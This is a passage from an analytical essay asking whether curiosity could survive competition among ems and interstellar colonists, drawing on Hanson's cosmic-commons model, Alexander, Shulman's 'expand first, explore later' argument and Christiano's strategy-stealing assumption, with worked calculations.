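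Retirement is a more promising refuge. The cost of running an em falls roughly in proportion to its speed, so an old em can live on very little by living slowly. In an example from Alexander's *Book Review*, a year at normal speed costs 100 dollars and an em has saved 10. At a thousandth of normal speed it needs 10 cents a year, which 1 per cent interest on its savings covers indefinitely. It experiences only a week every twenty years, but it can spend that week on whatever interests it. However, it cannot protect itself: Alexander expected a war to destroy its data centre within a couple of minutes of the em's own time, and Hanson also thinks the instability of em civilisation would limit how long slow retirees can expect to live.

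### Whether rest survives because it raises output

Alexander doubted that even the modest leisure Hanson described would last. In *Meditations on Moloch*, he listed spare resources, physical limits and coordination among the things that keep competition from stripping away what people value, and he expected technology to weaken all three. In an em economy, for example, wages near subsistence leave little to spare, and saving a rested copy gets around the physical limit of sleep.

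In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* he argued that fierce competition among minds that can edit themselves and each other must remove whatever does not add directly to output, including love, family, art and hobbies. His review of Hanson's book described how employers might do this editing. Stimulants already help people concentrate, and their side effects would hardly matter to a mind that has no body and can be restored from a backup, so employers would give them to every worker. If a worker's mind drifted to philosophy, its employer would raise the dose. Employers might also get control of their workers' reward centres, and then the workers would never want to think about anything but the task.

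Hanson answered in *Alexander on Age of Em* that this shows too little respect for how minds work. Their parts evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to throw them out. Breaks raise output however motivated a worker is. A wandering mind loses time on the current task but finds hidden problems and opportunities. People who do only their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who attend to their relationships. He used Alexander himself as an example, a psychiatrist with a demanding job who also writes long essays and would probably gain little from a drug that kept his mind on one thing.

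This is good evidence that rest and wandering thoughts are tied to productivity in human brains that nobody can edit, but it doesn't show that they must be in every mind. Hanson limited his claim to the early em era and offered no assurances about the long term. A commenter on his post pointed out that a company has to improve only one em slightly, because copies of that em can then take over a whole industry. The savings from an em that did the same work with 10 per cent less computing would pay for a great deal of research into making another, and every break in the working day would be a target for that research.

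Alexander's prediction has a gap too. Stimulants help people focus, but an engineer who thinks only about engines will not necessarily design better ones. If wandering thoughts do lead to good ideas, employers will pay for them, but only until another idle minute brings in less than another minute of work would. Hanson's argument gives no reason to expect curiosity beyond that point to survive.

Hanson also argued in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, that ems could be poor and still live in surroundings we would think luxurious. Another reader answered that ems who care about their surroundings would lose to ems who give all their attention to the job. Hanson allowed that the surroundings must not distract. Curiosity meets that condition less easily than beautiful scenery does, because a worker can ignore scenery, while curiosity takes up attention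 the employer is paying for.

Hanson did predict that automation would leave most jobs "at least modestly mentally challenging", in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted at Econlib. Caplan asked why the owners of ems would not drive them with threats of pain or sudden death instead. Hanson's answer in the book, as Alexander summarised it, was that slaves are less productive than free workers and that owners save little by enslaving someone who already works for subsistence wages.

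Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about the future, was less worried than Alexander. He distinguished losing what we care about in one identifiable step from losing it in many tiny ones. In the first case, people who value it can see what they are about to lose. He compared those who give it up anyway to people who stopped fearing that cameras steal souls once cameras became useful to them, and he took their choice as a sign that they had not cared much. That inference seems too quick, because a hungry man may sell books he loves, and minds that live near subsistence are in his position.

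McCluskey found gradual loss harder to answer. His example was someone who repeatedly gives up a millionth of what he cares about to double the rest. Trades that good would probably run out before much was lost. If doubling means running twice as many minds on the same hardware, and a human-like mind needs 10¹⁶ operations a second, 53 doublings would reduce each mind to about one operation a second, with a loss of only 53 millionths of what mattered. Worse trades are more dangerous. If each millionth saved only 0.01 per cent of the computation, reaching the same limit would take about 370,000 steps and more than a third of what mattered would be lost. Hard competition would push agents into trades like these, because any saving helps them against their rivals.

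McCluskey thought designers could make minds enjoy endless work without losing much that he valued. He also saw no good reason to keep working once all the local matter was in its most efficient form and the probes were on their way.

### Art and play as advertisements

Useless activities might survive because they impress others, which biologists call costly signalling. Only a fit peacock can carry the burden of a large tail, so peahens that choose mates by their tails choose well. Bostrom considered whether play, or even consciousness, might last among advanced minds as a similarly hard-to-fake sign of some other quality. Exploration fits this idea well, since an expedition to a useless moon would show that its sender had plenty to spare. Bostrom quoted a paper that counts landing people on the Moon among the prestige contests of nations.

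The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raised a similar hope in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025). He expects competition to return even in a technological utopia once one lineage begins to multiply exponentially, but he notes that sexual selection might favour great artistic taste or benevolence, and group selection might favour loyalty and companionship.

One of Bostrom's three reasons for scepticism is that many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and minds that copy themselves need no mates. This objection is strongest against Schwitzgebel's point about taste, which would hold only if new minds came from pairs of agents that chose each other. It is weaker against the wider hope, because displays can serve other purposes, as when nations and firms show off to allies and customers.

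He also thought that advanced minds would have easier ways to prove what they are. Lenders already look at bank statements rather than Rolex watches. An auditor that could inspect a mind directly might certify its abilities, so the mind would not need to put on displays to prove them. The certificate would still have to be hard to fake to be useful, but an honest agent could get one easily. Hanson similarly expects ems to show off less than we do, because they would be poorer and would know each other better.

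Oddly, people still show off in wasteful ways when they could prove the same things with documents. *Superintelligence 18* includes two possible explanations. Humans may have inherited a taste for art and play that is no longer useful, and selection has not had time to remove it. If so, minds that can edit themselves would remove it much faster. The other explanation applies to signals of conformity, which on some accounts include an ordinary education. Anyone who switches to a better signal looks like a nonconformist, so nobody wants to go first. A wasteful custom could therefore last a long time, at least until its followers faced competitors who had never adopted it.

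Bostrom's remaining objection was that many costly displays are worthless. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed much of their own wealth. Future displays might be more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song. The objection is especially strong for curiosity. If an expedition only has to prove that its sender is rich, the sender will choose the destination that most impresses the audience, or burn the fuel at home. But display may have produced sincere tastes before. If music and dancing began as ways to impress, people now enjoy them even when nobody is watching. Whether that could happen again depends mostly on how easy auditing becomes, since easy auditing would make display unnecessary and leave little reason to develop a taste for it.

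### What a world of power-maximisers might contain

All these defences might fail, and agents with locust-like values, which care only about their own expansion, might take over. Joe Carlsmith thinks completely unconstrained competition would plausibly be very bad, but he gives reasons why such a world might contain more of value than people expect. These agents would have to build spaceships and deal with new problems before their rivals did, so they would keep learning and try to become as intelligent as possible.

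The winning agents might be conscious. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to say what produces it, and it may come with any mind that can represent itself and its surroundings in enough detail. In that case competition could not remove consciousness without also removing abilities that the winners need. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* offers another reason, in reply to the philosopher Susan Schneider. She suggested that a superintelligence might not be conscious because it would find everything easy, and conscious thought seems to belong to tasks that take effort. Schwitzgebel answered that a superintelligence competing with others for the same resources would not find things easy.

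Rivalry might also keep the world varied, avoiding the sameness that people who fear a universe of paperclips dislike. Competition need not end with one winning design. Carlsmith pointed out that competitiveness has no single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses on land. If some strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the population could keep changing as an ecosystem does.

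Alexander took this much further in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*. He imagined an economy of tiny, fast agents that act almost entirely on reflex and vary by location, because asteroids and empty space suit different kinds of activity. From outside, the economy would look like a strange new physics. Self-copying patterns might arise in it, as they can in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Over a long time, these patterns might evolve into thinking beings who studied the economy as we study matter. Curiosity would then return, although the agents that made up these beings would have none. Alexander himself called this part of the essay "total crackpottery", and it shows at most that the outcome is conceivable.

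One general reason to doubt the more hopeful possibilities is that two things that usually occur together tend to stop doing so when someone optimises hard for only one of them. Carlsmith applied this to the idea that whatever works well is beautiful, using missiles as an example of something that works well but is not especially beautiful. He made a similar point about cooperation, which gives agents a reason to be kind to useful partners but not to the weak. Optimising for intelligence could likewise produce systems that lack consciousness. The conscious minds we know of are all animal brains, which provide little evidence about what an engineer could leave out.

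Locusts may not need to stay intelligent. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that a superintelligence could release a simple replicator in each galaxy to do the consuming. Carlsmith thought the replicator would struggle against clever rivals but accepted that it might withstand them in some conditions.

Even if locusts were conscious and their world endlessly varied, they would search that variety only for threats and opportunities. A locust might feel something as it scanned a new planet for metal, but it would have no reason to look again once it found the metal.

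## The race for unclaimed stars

A slightly slower lineage loses little while it and its rival spread through separate regions, but it may get nothing if both head for the same stars. Hanson uses the term *cosmic commons* for the resources in space that nobody owns yet and anyone can take. His 1998 paper models how colonists would behave after racing for them for a very long time. The model leaves out curiosity but is simple enough that we can add it.

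### How the wave moves

Hanson pictured space as a desert dotted with oases, such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds. Many fail on the way because of internal faults or collisions with dust and cosmic rays. A seed that reaches an empty oasis keeps it. Hanson thought it would be very hard to enforce ownership of empty oases against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumed that technology had stopped improving.

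The growth of a lineage from one generation to the next is

G = R(T − x/v) / (C × A)

- G is the number of seeds that one successful seed can expect to deliver to the next region.
- x is the distance a seed flies and v is its speed, so x/v is the flight time.
- T is the time from one landing to the next, so T − x/v is the time a colony has to grow.
- R is the stock of resources the colony has built up after growing for that long, less the fixed cost of a launch site.
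- C is the cost of launching one more seed, so R/C is the number of seeds launched.
- A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the flight.

C and A both depend on the seed's speed and on its hardness, meaning how well it withstands the hazards of the flight.

Suppose a colony grows for 200 years and then launches 12 seeds at half the speed of light towards oases 100 light-years away, a flight of another 200 years. If one seed in 12 survives, G is 1, and the lineage advances 100 light-years every 400 years, or a quarter of the speed of light.

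At the edge of the settled region every oasis ahead is empty, so only speed matters there. If G were 2, a colony could launch half as many seeds, leave some years earlier and still replace itself. Its descendants would pull ahead of everyone else and become the new edge. A lineage with G below 1 shrinks until it dies out. The front therefore settles on the plan with the largest x/T, the distance covered per unit of time, among the plans that keep G at 1. This happens even if nobody wants it, as long as some colonists at the front try the faster plan and pass it on.

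As a result, on average, exactly one seed from each launch survives to found a colony, whether the launch contains ten seeds or ten trillion. Doubling a seed's hardness means halving its failure rate per light-year. If every light-year of the journey is equally dangerous, this reduces the number of seeds that must set out to its square root. Hanson calculated that a trillion plain seeds are then worth a million seeds twice as hard, or a thousand four times as hard. A colony would therefore spend up to a million times as many resources per seed for the first doubling.

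### What curiosity costs at the front

Hanson did not calculate the cost of curiosity, but it follows from his equation in a few steps. Suppose every colony in a lineage spends a share c of its stock on exploring for its own sake just before it launches. It can then afford fewer seeds, so G drops to 1 − c, and the lineage would eventually die out if it changed nothing else. It can make good the loss by growing for longer. If its stock is growing at a rate g when it launches, replacing the missing share takes a time of about c/g. Each generation now lasts T + c/g instead of T, so the wave slows by a fraction of about

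c / (g × T)

The lineage could also change its flight distance or seed design, but this would hardly help when c is small, because the original plan was already the fastest.

In the example with 12 seeds, the colony's stock is growing by about 1.2 per cent a year at launch, so g × T is about 5. A colony that spends 1 per cent of its stock on curiosity waits about ten months longer in a 400-year generation, which makes its wave 0.2 per cent slower. By the time its rivals have covered a million light-years, it is 2,000 light-years behind them.

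The value of 5 for g × T is an example, but the model limits how small it can be. If the danger is the same in every light-year, then on the fastest plan g multiplied by the time a colony spends growing equals the natural logarithm of the number of seeds it launches. That logarithm is 2.5 for 12 seeds, and g × T is twice as large because the seeds spend half of each generation in flight. A colony that launches a trillion seeds has a g × T of at least 27.6, so spending 1 per cent of its stock on curiosity would slow expansion by at most 0.036 per cent, or about 360 light-years in a million.

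Curiosity delays expansion more if the colony devotes resources to it from the start, because resources used early would have multiplied before the launch. If the colony diverts 1 per cent of its growth throughout, it needs about 202 years to build the stock it would otherwise have built in 200. If a generation lasts 400 years, the two-year delay slows the wave by 0.5 per cent, or 5,000 light-years in every million. Diverting 1 per cent can never slow the wave by more than about 1 per cent, because the time in flight stays the same.

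These delays are small compared with the losses from compounding, but they can still matter. If the curious lineage is 0.2 per cent slower, it falls one flight behind after 500 generations, and if it is 0.5 per cent slower, it does so after only 200. Crossing the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light-years wide, takes 1,000 generations of 100 light-years each, so the curious lineage would finish between two and five flights behind. Its seeds would find most of the good oases already colonised, so it could travel through almost all the space its rivals had crossed and still own very little of it.

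Luck makes this outcome less clear-cut, because landings vary and so some fast colonists fall back while some slow ones get ahead. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson expected moderate competition to leave a mixture behind the edge, with unlucky colonists who had fast plans living among others with slightly slower plans. He thought intense competition more likely. A lineage with a 0.2 per cent handicap would last longest in the mixture, since its handicap is small compared with many kinds of bad luck.

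He called the winners "rapacious" and "hardscrapple", meaning they spend little on luxuries, since those resources could instead speed the growth of their colonies or the flight of their seeds. But he thought such colonists could still find value, nobility and happiness in their lives, as people living close to subsistence have through most of history.

### Exploring that the race does reward

Research gives no competitive advantage in this model, because there is nothing left to invent. Hanson justified this in 2008 by setting the model about a million years from now, long after our descendants have reached hard physical limits. He also assumed that everyone would have nearly the same technology. Both assumptions count against curiosity more than they might seem to, because they remove the main way an interest in how things work could bring enough advantage to justify the resources it uses.

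Research can make up for the growth it uses if it improves technology. In the example above, if the danger is the same in every light-year, cutting the rate at which seeds fail by 1 per cent speeds the wave by 0.5 per cent, and steadily diverting 1 per cent of growth slows it by the same amount. A lineage that gives up 1 per cent of its growth to study dust, shielding and engines therefore keeps its original speed if its discoveries cut the failure rate by 1 per cent. If it later stops the research and keeps the discoveries, it expands faster than a lineage that never did the research. That advantage disappears if its rivals copy the discoveries, because they get the same speed without having given up any growth.

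Hanson found that in a steady travelling wave, the value of landing at an oasis depends only on how far the oasis lies from the front at the time, not on the date. Colonists therefore don't discount an investment for being slow, as long as it benefits colonists in the same position relative to the front. On that condition, a discovery that takes a hundred generations is worth as much to them as one that takes a year. Hanson noted that this might matter for later models of research.

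But news of discoveries made far behind the front has to catch up with it. A message sent from 1,000 light-years behind arrives after about 1,300 years if the front moves at a quarter of the speed of light, and after 100,000 years if it moves at 99 per cent of the speed of light. Colonists on a very fast front could learn little from the settled worlds behind them, so they would have to do their own research.

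Even with fixed technology, colonists explore in order to find open oases. Hanson imagined that a seed looks ahead and gets a signal that an oasis is either open or taken. Let P be the share of oases already taken, and let ε be the seed's error rate, meaning the chance that a taken oasis looks open divided by the chance that an open one does. The chance Q of landing at an open oasis then satisfies

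(1 − Q) / Q = ε × P / (1 − P)

A blind seed has an error rate, ε, of 1. When 90 per cent of oases are taken, it finds an open one 10 per cent of the time. Cutting ε to 0.1 raises that to 53 per cent, so a colony could justify using up to about five times as many resources on the better seed. When only 10 per cent of oases are taken, the same improvement raises the chance from 90 to 99 per cent and justifies only about a tenth more resources. Seeds at the very edge don't need the improvement.

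Colonists who have fallen behind have another reason to search. They prefer a gamble to a steady middling speed, since only a stroke of luck can return them to the front. Hanson expected them to comb through uncertain technology and unfamiliar terrain for long shots that might help them catch up. This exploration is instrumental, though from a distance it might look like unusual curiosity. A laggard would look closely at a strange dust cloud if it might hide a shortcut, and would ignore the cloud after finding that it didn't.

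### What the front leaves behind

The race leaves some resources unused. Each colony has the resources to launch only a limited number of seeds, and some always fail. As oases fill up, the chance of landing at an open one falls, until a colony can no longer replace itself by launching seeds. If each colony could launch at most 1,000 seeds, aimed at random, settlement would have to stop before 99.9 per cent of oases were taken. Colonists also refuse oases where growth would be too slow. Hanson compared the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks almost untouched.

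He used this to explain why a colonisation wave might have passed our part of the galaxy without leaving obvious signs. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that matter around each of them intercepts less than 1 per cent of its light. That would be odd if advanced civilisations lived there and used whatever they could, but less so if colonists in a hurry found that collecting most of a star's light took too long to be worthwhile.

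Curious agents might survive on what the fastest colonists leave behind. Hanson pointed out that a slower wave of colonists could follow the first, living on resources that grew too slowly to interest the first colonists, and could have quite different preferences. If both waves started from the same place, a slower wave travelling at about 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would reach about half of its volume. A curious lineage that was only 0.5 per cent slower would reach more than 98 per cent of it. Hanson thought that his neglect of slower waves was perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. Selection would presumably also act within the slower wave, favouring the colonists who were best at reaching the leftovers first.

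In the 1998 model, colonists left behind still want to be near the front if they keep their ancestors' preferences. Each generation of stragglers stays longer at its oases before launching and falls further back on average. After an oasis launches its seeds, those who remain want to leave as soon as they can if the launch has slowed their growth. Hanson therefore expected few colonists far behind the front, and thought they would be in too much of a hurry to take on slow projects or talk to anyone like us.

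By 2008 Hanson had also suggested that a colony might occasionally fail to use all its stock in launching seeds, and that the remaining colonists could give up on the race and stay put. If a few did this at every oasis, or even at a few rare ones, they could soon fill the region behind the front with well-developed settlements. He described selection against leaving such colonists behind as weak. The speed formula supports this, since a colony with a g × T of 5 that leaves a thousandth of its stock behind slows its wave by only about 0.02 per cent, or 200 light-years in a million.

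The settlers would be hard to dislodge because holding resources would take far less than seizing them, a condition strategists call defence dominance. Even a moderately developed oasis could defend itself with fewer resources than an invader would use to cross the desert and take it. Long-range weapons might take few resources, but they would destroy an oasis without letting the attacker use it. The values of the first colonists who chose to stay would therefore shape the region for a long time. Hanson called these choices "somewhat arbitrary", because the race has not shaped them. The settlers' values need not include curiosity, but the race would do little to exclude it. Curious agents could plan to race first and explore after the front had passed only if they kept the wish to explore.

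This result also shows that a type of colonist's share of a region depends on both how common its ancestors were at the front and how often they stayed. A lineage that fell behind in the first few thousand generations would have nobody near the front to stay there. So being willing to stay put helps curious agents only if their lineage has kept up until then.

### The price of speed

How strongly the race selects against curiosity depends partly on how much energy a little extra speed requires. Because of relativity, it requires a lot near the speed of light. The table gives a probe's kinetic energy as a multiple of its rest energy, the energy its mass would release if converted completely. It also gives the share of a group's total mass that could fly as probes if the group converted the rest into energy to launch them. *Space races* gives the formula for this share.

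| Speed (c is the speed of light) | Kinetic energy ÷ rest energy | Years behind a light signal after a million light-years | Share of mass that can fly as probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 0.15 | 1,000,000 | 87% |
| 0.9c | 1.3 | 111,000 | 44% |
| 0.99c | 6.1 | 10,100 | 14% |
| 0.999c | 21.4 | 1,000 | 4.5% |
| 0.9999c | 69.7 | 100 | 1.4% |

Accelerating a probe to 0.999c instead of 0.99c takes about 3.5 times as much kinetic energy, and the probe arrives about 9,100 years sooner for every million light-years it travels. Going to 0.9999c multiplies the energy by about 3.3 again and saves only another 900 years. But a century's lead is enough to take an empty star, so rivals could still have a reason to spend the extra energy.

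Braking raises the energy needed at launch, because a probe that slows down with its own engine must carry fuel that also has to be accelerated. With a perfect engine that turns mass into light, a probe needs a launch mass of about 14 times its payload to stop from 0.99c and about 45 times to stop from 0.999c. Including this fuel, launching the same payload takes about 11 times as much energy at 0.999c as at 0.99c. With a fusion rocket, the launch mass at 0.99c would be several billion times the payload. Probes could carry less fuel by braking against something outside themselves, for example with a magnetic sail.

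Dust may limit a probe's speed even when energy is plentiful. *Space races* compares the energy of hitting a grain with the energy that holds a probe together. By its formula, a 30-gram diamond probe would break apart if it hit a 2.5-microgram grain at more than about 13 per cent of the speed of light. To survive the same grain, a probe would have to weigh at least 21 kilograms at 0.99c and 73 kilograms at 0.999c. Typical interstellar grains are more than a million times lighter than that one. The limit hardly matters if heavy grains are rare, but nobody is sure how common they are.

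Neither Hanson's 1998 paper, "Burning the Cosmic Commons," nor the 2008 chapter estimates what fraction of the commons a race would burn. The 1998 title suggests most of it, but the model is compatible with a very small fraction. A colony that captured all the light of a star like the Sun for 200 years would use about one fifty-millionth of the star's output over ten billion years. Only a colony that could quickly convert the star's matter into energy would use much more, and it is not clear that anyone can do that within the time the race allows.

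*Space races* estimates that the mass of one solar system, part of it converted to energy, could send 5.4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of probes, about the mass of a large asteroid, to each of ten billion stars in the galaxy at about 96 per cent of the speed of light. It concludes that settlement on this scale need not waste much unless a route is so dangerous that a group has to send enormous numbers of probes, or everyone in a race has reached the speed limit and can improve their chances only by sending more probes.

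The lottery can use up much of the prize. Suppose two groups compete for a prize worth V, such as an empty galaxy, and each wins a share equal to its share of the total effort. If each group also values the resources it already holds, a standard calculation in economics shows that each spends V/4, so together they use up half of the prize. Ten groups would use up 90 per cent. A group whose holdings are worth less than the amount it would like to spend will spend everything. Many groups would be in this position early on, when they own a few stars and are competing for a galaxy.

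But this kind of contest penalises curiosity less than a race for speed does. A group that puts 1 per cent less effort into a lottery than an otherwise equal rival wins, on average, 49.75 per cent of the prize instead of 50. In a race that goes to the fastest, the same 1 per cent could lose it the whole prize. Physical limits on speed may therefore protect curious agents by preventing anyone from winning by a small margin, even though they push everyone to send more probes.

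### Races with few generations

The selection argument depends on flights being short. Hanson assumed that no seed could make a single fast and reliable voyage of a million light-years, and that the quickest way to cover a long distance would be to stop often and build new seeds. The direct launches that Armstrong and Sandberg proposed would need only two or three generations of probes. Both accounts use nearly the same formula for danger. In *Space races*, the number of probes needed for one to arrive grows exponentially with the distance, the size of the probe and the density of dangerous grains, which is Hanson's constant risk per light-year expressed in terms of dust. They disagree about the distance at which the risk becomes serious.

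In the example with 12 seeds, this distance is about 40 light-years, and the fastest plan uses flights of 100 light-years. If the distance were 100,000 light-years, one flight could cross the galaxy. *Space races* gives some reason to think it is long. Using an assumed density of objects more than a kilometre across, the paper estimates that a probe crossing the whole Milky Way would have about a one in a billion chance of hitting one. Smaller debris is the main hazard, and estimates of that risk depend on how steeply the number of objects rises as their size falls. In most cases, a few probes are enough below some distance, and beyond it the number required becomes unmanageable.

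A 0.2 per cent handicap would take 500 generations to build up into a whole flight, so two or three generations are too few. Probes travelling between galaxies might make more stops, because the expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe relative to its destination. At half the speed of light, a probe that stops every billion years to refuel and speed up again can reach 86 per cent further than one that never stops. But galaxy clusters will lose contact with each other in about 100 billion years, which allows only about 100 such stops. A longer chain of generations would have to come from competition inside each galaxy.

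A short race can still shut out curious agents. In *Space races*, two groups leave the same place at the same time, and each can see what the other is doing. Neither can usefully attack a system the other has settled, because the owner would destroy it rather than give it up. The group with more resources then wins everything, because it can send probes of the same mass to the same destinations as its rival and put its extra resources into speed. A group that spent 1 per cent of its resources on curiosity before the launch would therefore lose every system they both wanted to an otherwise identical rival that hadn't. This happens in the first generation, so it doesn't involve selection.

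The poorer group can do better if it surprises its rival. It could send fewer but faster probes to a few of the best targets, or choose targets at random so that the richer group can't match its choices. If the richer group knew the plan, it could shift its resources and still win, though it would miss some targets at first. At the speed limit, the advantage of wealth shrinks further, and the poorer group may do well to launch probes with a large chance of failing.

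The poorer group could also gather resources close to home and launch later. In one example, a group uses 80 per cent of a solar system's resources to reach a star 200 light-years away in 240 years, at 0.83c. Its rival can reach only 0.55c, so the same trip would take it about 360 years. But if the rival first settles nearby systems and pools what it finds there, it can reach the star after 214 years in all. Gathering for less than seven years doesn't help, and gathering for more than forty gives the other group too long a head start. *Space races* adds that the richer group would make a serious mistake by letting this happen, because it could have claimed the nearby systems itself.

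Long flights also favor groups that keep doing research before they leave, at least until their technology has matured. A group arrives sooner by waiting to improve its engines whenever the improvement shortens the flight by more than the delay. Raising its speed from 0.99c to 0.999c saves 9.1 million years on a journey of a billion light-years, so even a million years of study would be worthwhile if rivals didn't claim the target in the meantime. On a journey of 200 light-years, the same improvement saves less than two years. Only useful knowledge is rewarded, but a group whose members enjoy finding things out would be at less of a disadvantage while research still improves the engines than at any other time in the race.

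Hanson gave his assumptions at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years, and did not claim that his version was the likely one. The assumptions include the variation and inheritance that any selection needs, and enough generations of colonisation. Variation may be the easiest of these conditions to meet. Even if nearly all the founders were curious, one or two colonists who wanted to win the race above all else could dominate the front, given enough generations. In a race of two or three generations, they would have little more than the stars they had the resources to reach themselves.

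## Expanding first and exploring later

In Hanson's frontier model, curiosity slows only the colonists who act on it before they launch their next seeds. Shulman replied in 2012 that colonists can wait. He imagined two civilisations that start to spread at about the same time from neighbouring stars, with nobody else in reach. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people leading rich, interesting lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could travel at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies within their range, and only then spend resources on the lives they care about. A curious lineage could likewise postpone exploring until the stars are claimed.

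### What waiting costs in speed

Under the plan, each probe also carries instructions for what to do after the race. Shulman pointed out that a probe already needs an AI able to run a settlement, along with star charts and a technical library, which might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The extra instructions might add a billionth to that. Data storage is a small part of a probe that also carries engines, shielding and factory equipment, so he thought the instructions might slow travel by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind the Locusts, a delay of less than four days at close to the speed of light. Chance differences in the spacing of stars or the number of meteorite strikes would matter far more.

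The colony in the previous section that spent 1 per cent of its stock on exploring before each launch fell 2,000 light-years behind for every million travelled. A trillionth comes to about 30 light-seconds over the same distance.

Instructions to explore could be even shorter than Shulman's estimate. If a million bits are enough to store a lineage's goals, they take up about one eight-trillionth of an exabyte. Shulman added that instead of the details, the probes could carry an order to obey messages that follow behind the frontier. The senders could then keep working out what they want to explore after the probes have left. But a rival able to forge those messages could take over the whole lineage.

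Someone must also want to build such probes. A reader of Shulman's post doubted that anyone would add a distant purpose that brought the builders nothing. Shulman answered that the first launches would take a huge mobilisation of resources and that bare replicators would not be an exciting cause, while probes with a further purpose could help with defence or send back information. The reader found it hard to believe that anyone would ship materials home between stars but thought scientific information a more plausible return, which favours curiosity in particular.

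### Why it matters that the race ends

A delay of a trillionth is harmless only because the race for resources ends. Shulman accepted that any penalty, however small, would be too much if unclaimed resources went on forever. Suppose the two home stars are 10 light-years apart. The Eudaimonians fall 10 light-years behind after travelling 10 trillion light-years, and a trillion light-years behind after a trillion trillion. By then the Locusts would have closed around them and taken nearly everything beyond, perhaps leaving the Eudaimonians a region billions of light-years across. But the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond some billions of light-years out of reach, so the race ends hundreds of times too early for this to happen. Shulman also relied on error-correcting codes to keep the instructions unchanged on the way.

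How much it makes sense to burn also changes as the race nears its end. Shulman expected Locusts behind the frontier to attempt absurdly wasteful projects. They might dismantle whole solar systems to build rockets with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of catching up, or use up clusters of galaxies to build telescopes whose findings made the front a trillionth faster for a while. Early in the race, the Eudaimonians would also burn stars wherever the speed gained was noticeable, because a star burned then can win many others. They should stop once burning a star is expected to win less than one more. Burning the last stars that anyone reaches wins no others, so only a Locust would do it.

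Agents would claim much of the universe in this late stage. Half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius, so if settlement spreads at a steady speed, agents would claim half of all the stars during the last fifth of the expansion.

Colonists far from the edge need not wait that long. Hanson, commenting on Shulman's post, agreed that agents who control much of the early frontier can end up with much of whatever nobody burns. They would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, and use an oasis for other things only once it was too far behind the front to make much difference. How long that takes depends on the front's speed. If the front moves at 99 per cent of the speed of light, a signal sent from a star 100 million years after the front has passed needs another 9.9 billion years to catch up. In a race that lasts 10 billion years, any signal sent later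 than that will not reach the front before the end, so a colony can then explore its own system without slowing the front. If the front moves at 90 per cent of the speed of light, the wait is a billion years.

### Stealing a rival's strategy

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the idea a more general form in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof about games in which an extra move can never hurt. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy as if moving second. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

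Christiano's version assumes that people with similar resources could do something analogous to whatever an AI with alien goals might do to gain influence over the long-run future. They would gain about as much influence and could decide later how to use it. If the same were true of curious agents, those that started with a third of the resources would on average finish with about a third. Their curiosity would make no difference until they began to use what they had gained.

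Christiano called this an assumption and listed at least eleven ways in which it could fail. Carlsmith gave a shorter list in his 2025 talk. An agent may refuse to lie or steal when its rivals will do both. It may have something fragile to protect, such as biological humans. It may spend resources to stop its values from drifting, while a rival doesn't care what its descendants want. The most competitive strategy may involve something the agent hates, or may reward whoever acts without stopping to think.

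Most of these could apply to curious agents. An agent that wants to see a world before anyone disturbs it will dislike taking worlds apart. An agent that likes to understand things before it acts may launch late. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought a rush to send the first probes could handicap anyone who wanted more time to reflect.

Copying a rival can also fail when both sides can lose. Suppose a curious agent and a conqueror both want the same galaxy, and either can start a war that gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of ruining the galaxy. If neither starts a war, each has an even chance of getting the galaxy. The curious agent decides first. The conqueror places no value on a galaxy it doesn't own, so it will start the war if the curious agent waits. The curious agent values an intact galaxy in the conqueror's hands at 70 per cent of what it would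 be worth in its own. It can therefore expect 60 per cent of the full value if it starts the war, 42 per cent if it waits for the conqueror to start it, and 70 per cent if it gives up the galaxy. It gives up the galaxy, even though it could make every move the conqueror makes, because unlike the conqueror it would rather lose the galaxy than see it ruined.

### How much patience the plan needs

Hanson cautioned that Shulman's plan requires "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

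Expanding first and exploring later takes more patience than one might expect. If a lineage spreads through a sphere at a steady speed, its holdings grow as the cube of the time since it set out, so after t years they grow by a fraction 3/t each year. Waiting is worthwhile only while that growth exceeds the rate at which the lineage discounts the future. A lineage that values exploring next year 1 per cent less than exploring this year should stop racing after about 300 years. To race for 10 billion years, it must discount by less than about three parts in 10 billion a year. A designer could set the rate to zero, but an upload with ordinary human impatience would stop racing almost at once.

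Patience may at least become more common. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson predicts that our descendants will take much longer views than we do, because habits evolve under competition. He also thinks that long views leave less room for doing what one likes. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can skip food and work to make art all day, but someone planning for a decade cannot. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the year but is less likely to last for decades. For the same reason, even a slight taste for exploring is more dangerous in a long competition than in a short one, and a patient lineage would see this and explore less.

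The plan must also allow for colonies misjudging when the race is over. Suppose 1 per cent of the colonies at each step decide too early that it has ended and stop launching seeds. The lineage then launches 1 per cent fewer seeds in every generation, just as if each colony had used 1 per cent of its stock for exploring. In the example with 12 seeds, this slows the wave by 0.2 per cent. A designer could prevent these early stops by making colonies very reluctant to stop, but then more of them might never stop. Selection also favours this reluctance, since the colonies that stop least readily go on to supply the front.

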